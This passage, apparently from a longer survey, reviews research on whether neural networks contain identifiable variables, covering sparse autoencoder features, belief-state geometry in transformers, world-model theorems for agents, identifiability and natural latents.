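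The set of units is called the dictionary, and its size affects which units appear. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. To put numbers on the example, let each colour and each shape have its own direction of length 1, all perpendicular, and let the nine coloured shapes be equally common. Let S be the number of active units, and let b be zero.

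| Dictionary | Active units per input | Average error | Loss if λ = 0.1 | Loss if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six units: one for each colour and each shape | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Six units: for each colour, one for circles and one for the other shapes | 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Nine units: one for each coloured shape | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With six units and a light penalty, the dictionary of separate colours and shapes has a lower loss than one with units such as "blue but not a circle". Under the heavier penalty, it has a higher loss. With nine units, a dictionary with one unit for each coloured shape has the lowest loss under both penalties. The network represents colour and shape separately in every case, so finding a unit for blue squares does not show that the network has a variable for blue squares.

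### Untrained networks

Researchers often judge units by whether people or language models can describe them. In the automated version, a language model reads texts that activate a unit and writes a description. The score depends on how well a language model can use the description to predict where the unit is active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good interpretability score shows that the network learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The trained and random versions scored noticeably differently for the smallest models, but about the same for the larger ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word received a new random list of numbers every time it appeared.

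Units from random networks, however, tended to respond to one particular word, whereas units from trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be sparse, since most words and topics are absent from most texts, and that a random network may preserve or even increase this sparsity. A unit for the word "salt" could then be easy to describe because of the text rather than anything the network had learned.

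A high score therefore supports only the claim that the activations have some sparse structure that people can describe. The learned directions may also contribute less to the score than expected. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

### Different seeds

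If the units belong to the network, autoencoders that start from different random values should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with different starting values and 32,768 units each on one layer of a small Pythia model, using the same data in the same order. They matched each unit in one autoencoder with a unit in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if both the directions that activate the units and the directions the units write had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Only 42% of the units were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Many unshared units had good descriptions, so a good description did not guarantee that another autoencoder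 would find the same unit.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 units, and estimated how often each unit reappears in the other runs. They compared units only by the directions they write, and allowed several units in one run to match the same unit in another. About 52% of the units reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Longer training reduced this unstable share until it levelled off at around 8%.

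Removing the stable units also did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions than removing the unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable units. They did this to make the comparison fair, because the unstable units were active less than half as often. Fragments of words were mentioned in 39% of the descriptions of unstable units, compared with 11% for stable units.

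When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a version that had random weights, most of the stable units disappeared, although many units still had good descriptions. Seed stability thus detects something that training put into the network and the description scores miss. But it can't show that the network uses the units separately. In the coloured-shapes example, autoencoders with nine units might find the same nine combinations with every seed.

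The matching rule can also match different features. The directions for "blue" and "blue square" in that example have a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.707, so they would pass a threshold of 0.7. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never come that close, so a match is good evidence that the directions are related, but weaker evidence that two runs found the same feature.

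The choice of method also affects stability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, autoencoders that penalise the sum of their units' activations had almost no unstable units, but with a similar number of active units they explained 83% of the variance in the network's activations, compared with 89% for TopK autoencoders.

### A subspace without particular directions

Unstable units may still reflect something in the network. A network might store twenty features in directions that all lie in one plane. Any two directions in the plane that aren't parallel are enough to describe every point in it, if negative amounts are allowed, so many sets of units could rebuild the activations about equally well. Different seeds would then find the same plane but divide it up differently. Factor indeterminacy is similar, but it arises from a part of the factor that no test measures.

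Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial activations in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own directions, and another twenty shared a plane. The autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly. The directions they found for the other twenty reappeared from run to run only about a quarter of the time, although the runs partly agreed on the plane.

The unstable units in GPT-2 follow a similar pattern. They occupy fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions among one run's unstable units explain nearly as much of the variance in other runs' unstable units as in their own. This is only moderate evidence by itself, because the unstable units spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of unrelated directions. The evidence is stronger because a classifier trained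 to recognise unstable directions in one run did about as well on another run, which suggests that they come from a recognisable region.

This evidence supports the claim that the network has structure in a certain subspace, but not that it has a feature along any particular unstable direction. It also leaves open whether particular features exist there, since the autoencoders failed to find the twenty definite features in the artificial network's plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that other mechanisms may produce some of the unstable units in real models.

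### Larger dictionaries

Researchers had noticed that units split as dictionaries grow. For example, a unit for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate units for letters, digits and encoded text. Leask and colleagues studied the effect systematically, using eight autoencoders of 768 to 98,304 units for one layer of GPT-2 and two autoencoders for a Gemma model.

The researchers inserted units from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If a unit reduced the reconstruction error, it added information the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it increased the error, it mostly repeated what was already there, and the researchers could swap it with its counterparts in the smaller autoencoder. The smaller autoencoders were incomplete. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 units had one for the phrase "make sure", while the one with 768 had no similar unit.

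Some units in the larger dictionaries resembled several units in the smaller ones, as a unit for blue squares would resemble both "blue" and "square". To break such units into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 units. It described each direction using about four of its own 2,304 units. For example, it described a unit for Albert Einstein as a combination that included units for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right original unit from five options for 73% of a sample of 1,000 units.

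This is good evidence that the larger units can be divided, but it is less clear that the parts exist in the network itself. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the parts it finds depend partly on its dictionary size and its limit on active units. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of features, and advise researchers to choose the size that suits their task.

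Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view. They assume that each of a model's activation vectors combines at most K of M directions, and that different sparse combinations produce clearly different activations. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary of M units can reconstruct the activations exactly with at most K active units per input. No other dictionary can do it with fewer than K, and any dictionary with fewer than M units needs at least 2K active units for some inputs.

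The theorem is compatible with Leask and colleagues' example, in which nine units rebuild the coloured shapes with one active unit instead of two. "Varied enough" means that every set of K features must occur together in many different proportions. The example does not meet this condition, because no input is both red and blue, and blue squares always contain the same amounts of blue and square. If the amounts varied independently, a single "blue square" unit could not rebuild them all. The condition is also hard to meet in real text, where many features exclude one another.

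Peng and colleagues also derive that a dictionary too small to contain every feature should, with a suitable number of active units, find the most common features first and keep them as it grows. They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the units in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match at all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their units, whereas a standard method that ignores sparsity shared at most 15% and usually none. In some hierarchies, a unit for a general category disappeared as the dictionary grew, as in earlier reports of splitting, but came back at larger sizes.

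These results are hard to explain if dictionary size alone determines the units. They support the existence of a few thousand common features, but 4,000 units are only about 3% of the largest dictionary, so the test provides little evidence about the rest. Units could also persist because the same regularities recur in the texts, which an untrained network would receive too.

### What a single unit responds to

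A unit can reappear in every run and still not track the concept in its description. Someone who searches thousands of units for one that tracks sentiment will, by chance, find some that seem to. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tries to control such false discoveries with knockoffs, artificial copies of the units' activations that have the same correlations as the originals but are made without using the sentiment labels.

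Enkhbayar took the 512 most active units of an autoencoder for a small Pythia model, made a knockoff of each, and trained one classifier on all 1,024 to predict whether film reviews were positive. Each unit's score W is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A unit that adds no information about sentiment is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of very negative scores indicates how many very positive ones are due to luck. The method picks the lowest threshold t for which

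(1 + number of units with W ≤ −t) / (number of units with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

It selected 129 units, of which no more than about 10% should be false discoveries on average.

The test does not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that about a quarter of the units are genuine and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. A genuine unit for salt would fail it, and so might a sentiment unit that duplicates others. Passing is evidence that a unit carries information about sentiment that the other 511 do not, but the test does not address whether the network uses that information. The guarantee also assumes that the distribution of the activations is known. Enkhbayar approximated it with a bell curve, which is a doubtful fit for units whose activations are often exactly zero.

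Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for the opposite mistake, a unit that is inactive when it should be active. They showed a language model texts that activate a unit, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these also activated the unit. In an autoencoder with about a million units, 1,347 of the units they tested had very good descriptions. Of these, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts probably don't explain these results. Human judges could not distinguish 79% of the texts that failed to activate the unit from ones that had activated it, and the figure for texts that had activated it was only slightly higher, at 83%.

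About 6% of the well-described units were clearly unreliable. The true share could be different, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude nearly four-fifths of the units they sampled, including rare ones. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. One known cause is absorption, in which a unit for mathematics does not activate on algebra because a more specific unit is already active, and the sparsity penalty is lower with one active unit than with two. A network is unlikely to have a variable for mathematics except algebra. The unit's low sensitivity is evidence against the claim that it represents mathematics, but the network may still do so.

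### The error that remains

Even large sparse autoencoders do not reconstruct a network's activations exactly. Researchers call the unexplained part dark matter, after the unseen matter that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies. Some researchers infer that this unexplained part contains features nobody has found.

Results from small autoencoders directly support this inference. When the "make sure" unit was active, error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 in the autoencoder that lacked the unit, about twice the rise in the one that had it. Adding units to a dictionary has repeatedly turned unexplained error into units that people can describe, so it is reasonable to expect that adding more will do the same.

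Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to estimate how much of the reconstruction error missing features could explain. They trained linear maps to predict the error from the activations of Gemma and Llama models, and these maps predicted between 15% and 72% of its variance, depending on the autoencoder. In some middle layers, when the number of active units was held fixed, larger dictionaries reduced the part of the error that the maps could predict, but the rest stayed roughly constant. Engels and colleagues infer that the predictable part contains the features that larger dictionaries would find.

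A missing feature would leave an error of this kind. If a feature has strength f and direction w, and the dictionary has no unit for it, the error includes fw, which is a linear function of the activations whenever f is. But a component that varies a little on every input would leave the same kind of error, because a few active units can't reproduce it. When Engels and colleagues extended the observed trends to larger dictionaries, some predictable error remained at every size, so not all of it can be due to features that a larger dictionary would find.

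The unpredictable part of the error probably has other causes. Some of it may come from representations that are not single directions. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a few straight directions reproduce only roughly. Some may come from the autoencoder's quick way of choosing its activations, though a slower and more careful method reduced the unpredictable error only slightly. Autoencoders trained on this error did worse and found units that were harder to interpret. The error still damaged the language model's predictions in proportion to its size, just as the predictable part did.

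In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where irregularities in the orbit of Uranus had led them to look. Irregularities in Mercury's orbit led some of them to expect another planet, Vulcan, but these came from an error in Newton's theory of gravity. Dark matter in a network, the part of its activations that sparse autoencoders leave unexplained, could likewise mean that the list of features is incomplete or that activations are not sums of a few features. The evidence favours a mixture of the two. It justifies claiming that undiscovered features exist, but not estimating their number, because an estimate depends on assuming that trends continue.

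### Are features parts of meaning?

Some philosophers have asked whether the units show how language models represent meaning. On one view, the meaning of "king" is a combination of simpler parts such as "royal", "masculine" and "leader". On a holistic view, its meaning depends on its relations to other words, such as being closer to "queen" than to "breakfast". In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) defends holism against the suggestion that sparse autoencoders have found these simpler parts.

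One argument is that the autoencoder's units must be parts of what a word's activations represent, because the autoencoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the units. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, we can rebuild many words from shared columns, but the columns are not parts of the words' meanings. This is a good reply to the argument from reconstruction alone, but it is weaker against units that people can describe and that change a model's behaviour when researchers activate them, because the columns have neither property. Grindrod agrees that such effects on behaviour suggest a causal role.

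Jerry Fodor objected to theories that divide meanings into parts. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, we should be able to mean that something else on its own. But whatever distinguishes red from other colours seems to apply only to coloured things, so "coloured" adds nothing. Grindrod notes that autoencoder units make this puzzle worse because they can be active to different degrees, and it is unclear what "king" would mean with half as much "royal". A defender of parts can answer that degrees are an advantage, since definitions may have failed because they treated each part as either present or absent.

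Grindrod's main objection is that the units do not look like basic meanings. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, one autoencoder's strongest unit responds to forms of the word "grow", which does little to analyse the word's meaning. Other units respond to video compression standards or to a keyword in computer code. Dictionaries with millions of units have more units than there are words, so they need not contain a small stock of basic meanings. Grindrod suggests treating units as further items in the network of similarities, on a par with words. This requires the items to be countable, but there are infinitely many directions between any two units. Grindrod answers that we should not expect a direction halfway between, for example, the units for salt and air conditioning to be a meaningful feature.

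If Peng and colleagues are right, better training would yield units that look more basic. They compare their atomic features to concepts that nearly all human languages have words for. But even a unique set of directions would not refute holism. Suppose "king" is royal + masculine and "queen" is royal + feminine, where the three directions are perpendicular and equal in length. Their cosine similarity is then 0.5. The directions determine the similarities between words, but they can't be recovered from those similarities alone, because rotating all the words together changes the directions and leaves every similarity the same. A holist can therefore accept that the directions exist and still hold that only the similarities matter for meaning.

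Interventions could show that a model's later layers use the royal direction, which a holist can also accept. They would not show that being royal is part of what "king" means, because a model might use a direction for wearing a crown in the same way, and a king can lack a crown without contradiction. Quine doubted that any principled line separates what a word means from what is generally true of the things it applies to. If he was right, a complete list of a model's features would not provide that line.

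## Can mathematics guarantee that a capable model contains a given variable?

For some tasks, we can prove without looking inside a system that it must keep track of a certain quantity to succeed. A simple example is reading bits one at a time and reporting after each whether the number of ones so far is even.

The device reads each bit only once, so its internal state must hold any information about earlier bits that it will use later. The correct output is "even" before any bits arrive and "odd" after a single 1. A device that was in the same state both times would give the same output, so it needs at least two states. Two are enough if it changes state on every 1 and stays in the same state on every 0.

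The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, generalises this argument. Two histories are equivalent if the correct report is the same for both now and will stay the same whatever bits come next. For example, 1 and 0111 are equivalent because both contain an odd number of ones. The smallest device that does the task perfectly has one state for each class of equivalent histories, and any two such devices differ only in the names of their states.

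Larger devices can do the task too. For example, a device could count ones up to three and then start again from zero. Its four states form two groups, 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, and each 1 in the input moves it from one group to the other. The states that any correct device can reach divide into two groups in the same way. Correct behaviour therefore proves that a record of odd and even exists, and fixes how it changes but not its physical form, which could be a voltage, a light switch or the position of a gear.

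The proof assumes that the device is right about every possible stream and that it cannot look back at earlier bits. No amount of testing can establish the first premise if we don't know how many states the device has, because its answers might change after a million bits. A transformer can look back at everything in its input, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

### Belief states

A language model has to predict text that is partly random, so we need to define equivalence using probabilities. Two histories are equivalent if every possible continuation has the same probability after one as after the other.

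*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to predict what a trained network's activations should look like. The data come from hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. One example repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. It has three hidden states, and it emits 0 from S₀, 1 from S₁, and either bit with equal probability from Sᵣ.

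Suppose an observer knows the pattern but not where in the cycle the source is. The best the observer can do is keep a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities, η, is the observer's belief state. When a symbol x arrives, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another, and **1** is a column of ones. Dividing by ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1** makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

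| Bits seen so far | S₀ | S₁ | Sᵣ | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The histories 1, 0 and 0, 1 lead to the same prediction for the next bit, but they are not equivalent. Suppose the next bit is a 1. After 1, 0, this means the source was in S₁, so the following bit will be random. After 0, 1, it means the 1 was the random bit, so the following bit must be 0. A predictor that treated the two histories alike would predict the next bit equally well but the bit after it less well.

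A recurrent network, which carries a single internal state forward from symbol to symbol, provably must keep all such histories apart to predict optimally. Shai and colleagues consider it much less obvious that transformers must do the same, and treat this as a hypothesis to test.

Even for a recurrent network, the theorem does not guarantee that the network represents the source's actual hidden states. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same stream, so predicting it perfectly does not determine which of them did. For some streams, the most compact source is a quantum system. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that activations of networks trained on such a stream fit the belief states of that quantum source better than those of a classical approximation. This match is only structural and does not imply that the network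 itself is quantum.

### Looking for belief states in networks

With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. The possible belief states for a source called Mess3 form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on symbols from Mess3 and used linear regression to map its 64 final-layer activations to the correct belief states. The fractal appeared and became sharper during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to only 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the regression's outputs collapsed to a point at the centre of the triangle.

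Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that, for Mess3, linear maps convert belief states into next-symbol probabilities and back. The fractal could therefore just be the network's prediction of the next symbol.

A source called RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ, provides a better test. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these states. These distances agreed closely with those between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement) and much less well with the differences in next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). However, no single layer contained the whole geometry, so the researchers had to combine the activations from all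 layers to find it.

These representations are linear because of how the models are trained, not because mathematics requires it. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) adds that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier symbols, changes how it updates its belief states, so even trained networks may depart from the ideal geometry.

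Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six ordinary language models. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 sources that the models could predict well but that were probably absent from their training data. Linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. Patching and steering within the directions the probes had found kept predictions about as good as the unaltered model's, while inserting an unrelated belief state made them substantially worse. But the main model tested, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted only about as well as a rule that uses the last three to five symbols, so its activations apparently contained more information about the source than its output reflected.

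Natural text is harder to test because nobody knows what the hidden states are. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore added a known hidden variable. While a language model wrote ordinary text, he steered it at each token along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction usually stayed the same, and occasionally moved to a neighbour on a ring. He then trained a small transformer on the text. A probe for the ideal observer's belief about the active direction reached an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.41 on a control network trained on text steered by the same eight directions in random order. Most of the probe's success therefore required only that the network recognise the effects of the eight directions. The remaining 0.08 is modest evidence that the network had learned how the hidden variable moves. As further evidence, the network's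 average activations for the eight states fitted a ring in the true order better than in any of the other 2,519 possible orders, while the control network's did not.

When researchers haven't planted a variable, they have to search for shapes that look like belief states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a group of units can produce such a shape just by covering different ranges of one underlying quantity. In its search of a pretrained model, only one cluster passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

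Mathematics can also make a hidden structure look more significant than it is. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves that any pair of parallel streams could have come from two agents that respond to each other. So if an agent can be any process that turns inputs into outputs, "two interacting agents produced this" is true of every such pair. The proof does not settle whether a network keeps separate beliefs about the two agents. Doing so can save many dimensions. If each agent has three hidden states and one agent has two possible actions, a joint belief can need 17 dimensions, but separate beliefs need only 7. Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers on streams from two such agents and found the two beliefs in separate subspaces. When they replaced the belief about one agent, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied.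 This did not work for every process they tried.

### Agents that can reach many goals

Unlike a predictor, which only observes, an agent also acts on its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment behaves.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent always sees which one it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent has a policy, a rule that gives one action for each goal and history. Goals can be sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can then calculate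 an estimate P̂ of each probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 201, the estimate of a probability of 0.5 is off by at most 0.053. Relative to the probability being estimated, the guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error could be as large as 0.0033, more than three times P.

In the proof, we offer the agent a series of choices. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup 70% of the time. We ask the robot either to press the left button and then succeed at most k times in 100 attempts, or to press the right button and then succeed more than k times. If k is 50, more than 50 successes is much more likely, so a good agent presses the right button. If k is 90, it presses the left one. A perfect agent switches at k = 70, where the two outcomes are about equally likely. The switch gives us the probability, 70 out of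 100, so we don't have to watch the robot pick up a cup. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, because the wrong choice barely lowers its chance of success when the two outcomes are almost equally likely, and this causes the error in our estimate.

The goals have to take several steps. Richens and colleagues describe an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its first action, and it can act optimally without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. But the theorem may require more competence than necessary. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, but a similar procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

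Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two other restrictions. The theorem still holds, with a larger error, if the agent chooses its actions partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. He also extends it to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment. This second extension matters for claims about hidden variables because the agent in the original theorem sees every state, and only the probabilities of moving between states are hidden.

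*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem about changes to the environment instead of changes of goal. An agent that continues to do well under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which is a stronger conclusion than the one about changes of goal. Suppose two features of a state, such as a barometer reading and the air pressure, always change together. An agent can reach its goals by knowing only how likely each combination is. To cope with someone tampering with the barometer, it also needs to know that the reading depends on the pressure and not the reverse.

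### Where is the model?

The theorems are about the agent's policy, the whole pattern of its choices, so they do not establish where in the agent the model is, or even that it is in the agent's network. A huge table listing the robot's move for every goal and history would define the same policy as the robot's. One could work out the 70% from the table by finding where the first move switches from right to left as k rises, although no entry contains that number. An agent that consulted an external simulator before each move could also satisfy the theorems, even if its own network contained no model of the environment.

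Richens and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that the theorem proves that a world model is "encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use". The theorem does not establish that the agent encodes anything by the stricter standard for an encoded variable, which requires later computation to use the value.

The theorem is less trivial than the result that, for every algorithm, some alignment map fits it to a network. Researchers fit such a map to one network at a time, so the map itself can contain the answers. Richens and colleagues use one procedure for all agents and environments that meet their assumptions, and its only input is the agent's choices. The 70% figure for the gripper must therefore come from the agent.

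In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a well-known proof that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that, even under strong assumptions, the proof shows only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, so a regulator that did the same thing in every state would count as a model.

If an agent meets the premises, we can be sure the information is somewhere in whatever produces its choices. This is a good reason to look for it, but finding it still takes probes and interventions.

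### Which axes did the data come from?

These theorems start from what a system does. Causal representation learning starts from data, and its researchers ask whether data alone determine the variables that produced them. The standard counterexample has two independent variables, z₁ and z₂, that each follow the same bell curve, called a Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

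p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre, so the cloud of data is round. Now let u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2, which rotates the axes by 45°. Since u² + v² = z₁² + z₂², u and v have the same density and are also independent. If one person says that z₁ and z₂ produced the data and another says that u and v did, their predictions are identical, and even infinite data could not show who is right. Any other angle would work too. Factor indeterminacy is a different problem, in which we know how strongly each test depends on the factor but not how much of the factor each person has.

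We can sometimes recover variables with other distributions from the data. If z₁ and z₂ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the data fill a square. The square is a diamond when plotted on the rotated axes, and u and v are no longer independent. When u has its largest value, the point is at a corner and v has to be 0. We can therefore find the original axes by looking for independent coordinates. This works for any number of variables that mix linearly, as long as no more than one of them is Gaussian. We still can't determine the variables' order, signs or scales.

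If the mixing can be nonlinear, the shape of the data no longer helps us recover the original variables. We could stretch each evenly spread variable until it followed a bell curve, rotate the two, and squeeze each result until it was evenly spread again. This gives two new independent variables with the same distribution as the originals, but each is a mixture of both originals. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs from 1999 and 2019 that we cannot recover latent variables without labels unless we assume further structure.

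Pairs of examples that differ in only some of the latent variables can supply that structure, because we can look for axes along which those changes happen separately. Interventions on the variables themselves can also supply it.

| What we know | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, linear mixing | Any rotation or reflection of the axes |
| Independent variables, at most one of them Gaussian, linear mixing | Order, sign and scale |
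| Independent variables, unrestricted mixing | Infinitely many different mixtures |
| Pairs of examples that show the variables changing separately, under the assumptions of the method that Joshi and colleagues describe | Order and scale |

Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing the filings won't reveal the difference, but bringing a magnet close will. In their view, identifiability concerns what we can recover with the means available, not what exists. That seems right, and we can still make some definite claims. In the Gaussian example, the number of variables and each point's distance from the centre are the same whichever axes we choose, so we can assert these facts without choosing. Lewis similarly came to accept whatever is true of all sufficiently similar realisers.

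Researchers studying a neural network also have evidence beyond the distribution of its activations. If a layer's activations form a perfectly round cloud, no method that uses only their distribution can find special axes. But the next layer may respond to some directions and not others, and researchers can find out which by reading its weights or intervening on the network.

### Natural latents

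Two good predictors of the same data may use different latent variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one predictor's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other's latent variables, whatever those are.

Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent once we fix its value. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation, and it is the same as local independence. Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine its value on their own.

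In the earlier example, half the people in a group know French. They get each vocabulary question right 90% of the time, and the others 20%. With two questions, knowing French meets the mediation condition but not redundancy, because a single answer doesn't settle whether someone knows the language. If each person instead answers two batches of 50 questions, French speakers get about 45 right in each batch and the others about 10. Either batch alone is then enough to tell the two groups apart, with less than one mistake in a million people. The batches are still independent among people who know French, and among those who don't. Knowing French is therefore very nearly a natural latent for the two batches.

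The theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. Both halves of the proof are short in the exact case:

1. Suppose Alice's latent is natural, and fix the value of Bob's. X₁ and X₂ are then independent. We can calculate Alice's latent from X₁, and also from X₂, and the two answers always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. So once Bob's latent has a fixed value, Alice's does too.
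2. Suppose Alice has the guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because fixing X₁ trivially makes it independent of X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ as well. This is the redundancy condition.

Bob might record where each person grew up, what they studied and how well they remember words, but not whether they know French. If his records make the two batches independent, we can still calculate from them, almost without error, who knows French.

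The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, then repeats the process. The two results nearly always agree unless the bias is close to one half. The two batches are independent given the coin's bias, so the bias must nearly determine the majority result. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the remaining uncertainty is about 0.06 bits on average.

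This theorem is one of the few results that could justify saying that a network has a variable for something before anyone has examined the network. If the network predicts both batches as well as Alice does, and its latent variable makes them independent, then that variable determines who knows French. But the proof allows Bob to use X₁ itself, so a network that stored all 50 answers from the first batch would satisfy the theorem, just as a sufficiently powerful probe can recover the variable from any layer that keeps its inputs distinct. The theorem therefore guarantees that we could calculate who knows French from the network's latent variable, but not that the network does this calculation.

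Wentworth and Lorell suggest why a capable model might contain a natural latent. A natural latent is the smallest variable that makes the observations independent of one another, since every other such variable determines it. A system with little room to pass information from one observation to the next might therefore tend to represent the natural latent and drop the rest. Their argument is plausible, but they do not prove it.

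Many sets of observations also have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observations always agree about something and are otherwise independent. The two batches very nearly meet this condition, but two single questions do not. A weaker notion requires only that each observation tell us almost everything the other could about the latent, even if neither determines its value. The web version of *Natural Latents* announced a proof that whenever a variable of this weaker kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too, even if the conditions hold only approximately. A later note on the same page withdraws the proof because of a fatal flaw, and the question remains open.

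### The same function with different similarities

Researchers often compare networks by which inputs produce similar activations in each. They calculate this similarity for every pair of inputs and collect the results in a table called a representational similarity matrix. One might expect two networks that do the same task equally well to have similar tables.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that they need not. They study networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, which compute

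ŷ = W₂W₁x

The hidden activations are h = W₁x. Let Q be any invertible linear map on h, such as a rotation or a stretch. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations from h to Qh but leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q.

Suppose that "cat" and "dog" produce the hidden activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. If Q leaves (1, 0) alone and turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), the similarity rises to about 0.71. The network still gives the same answers, but its activations now make cats and dogs appear similar. Braun and colleagues demonstrated how freely hidden activations can vary without changing a network's answers. They chose weights for which the activations of the items in a classification task formed the shape of an elephant, and the network still classified every item correctly.

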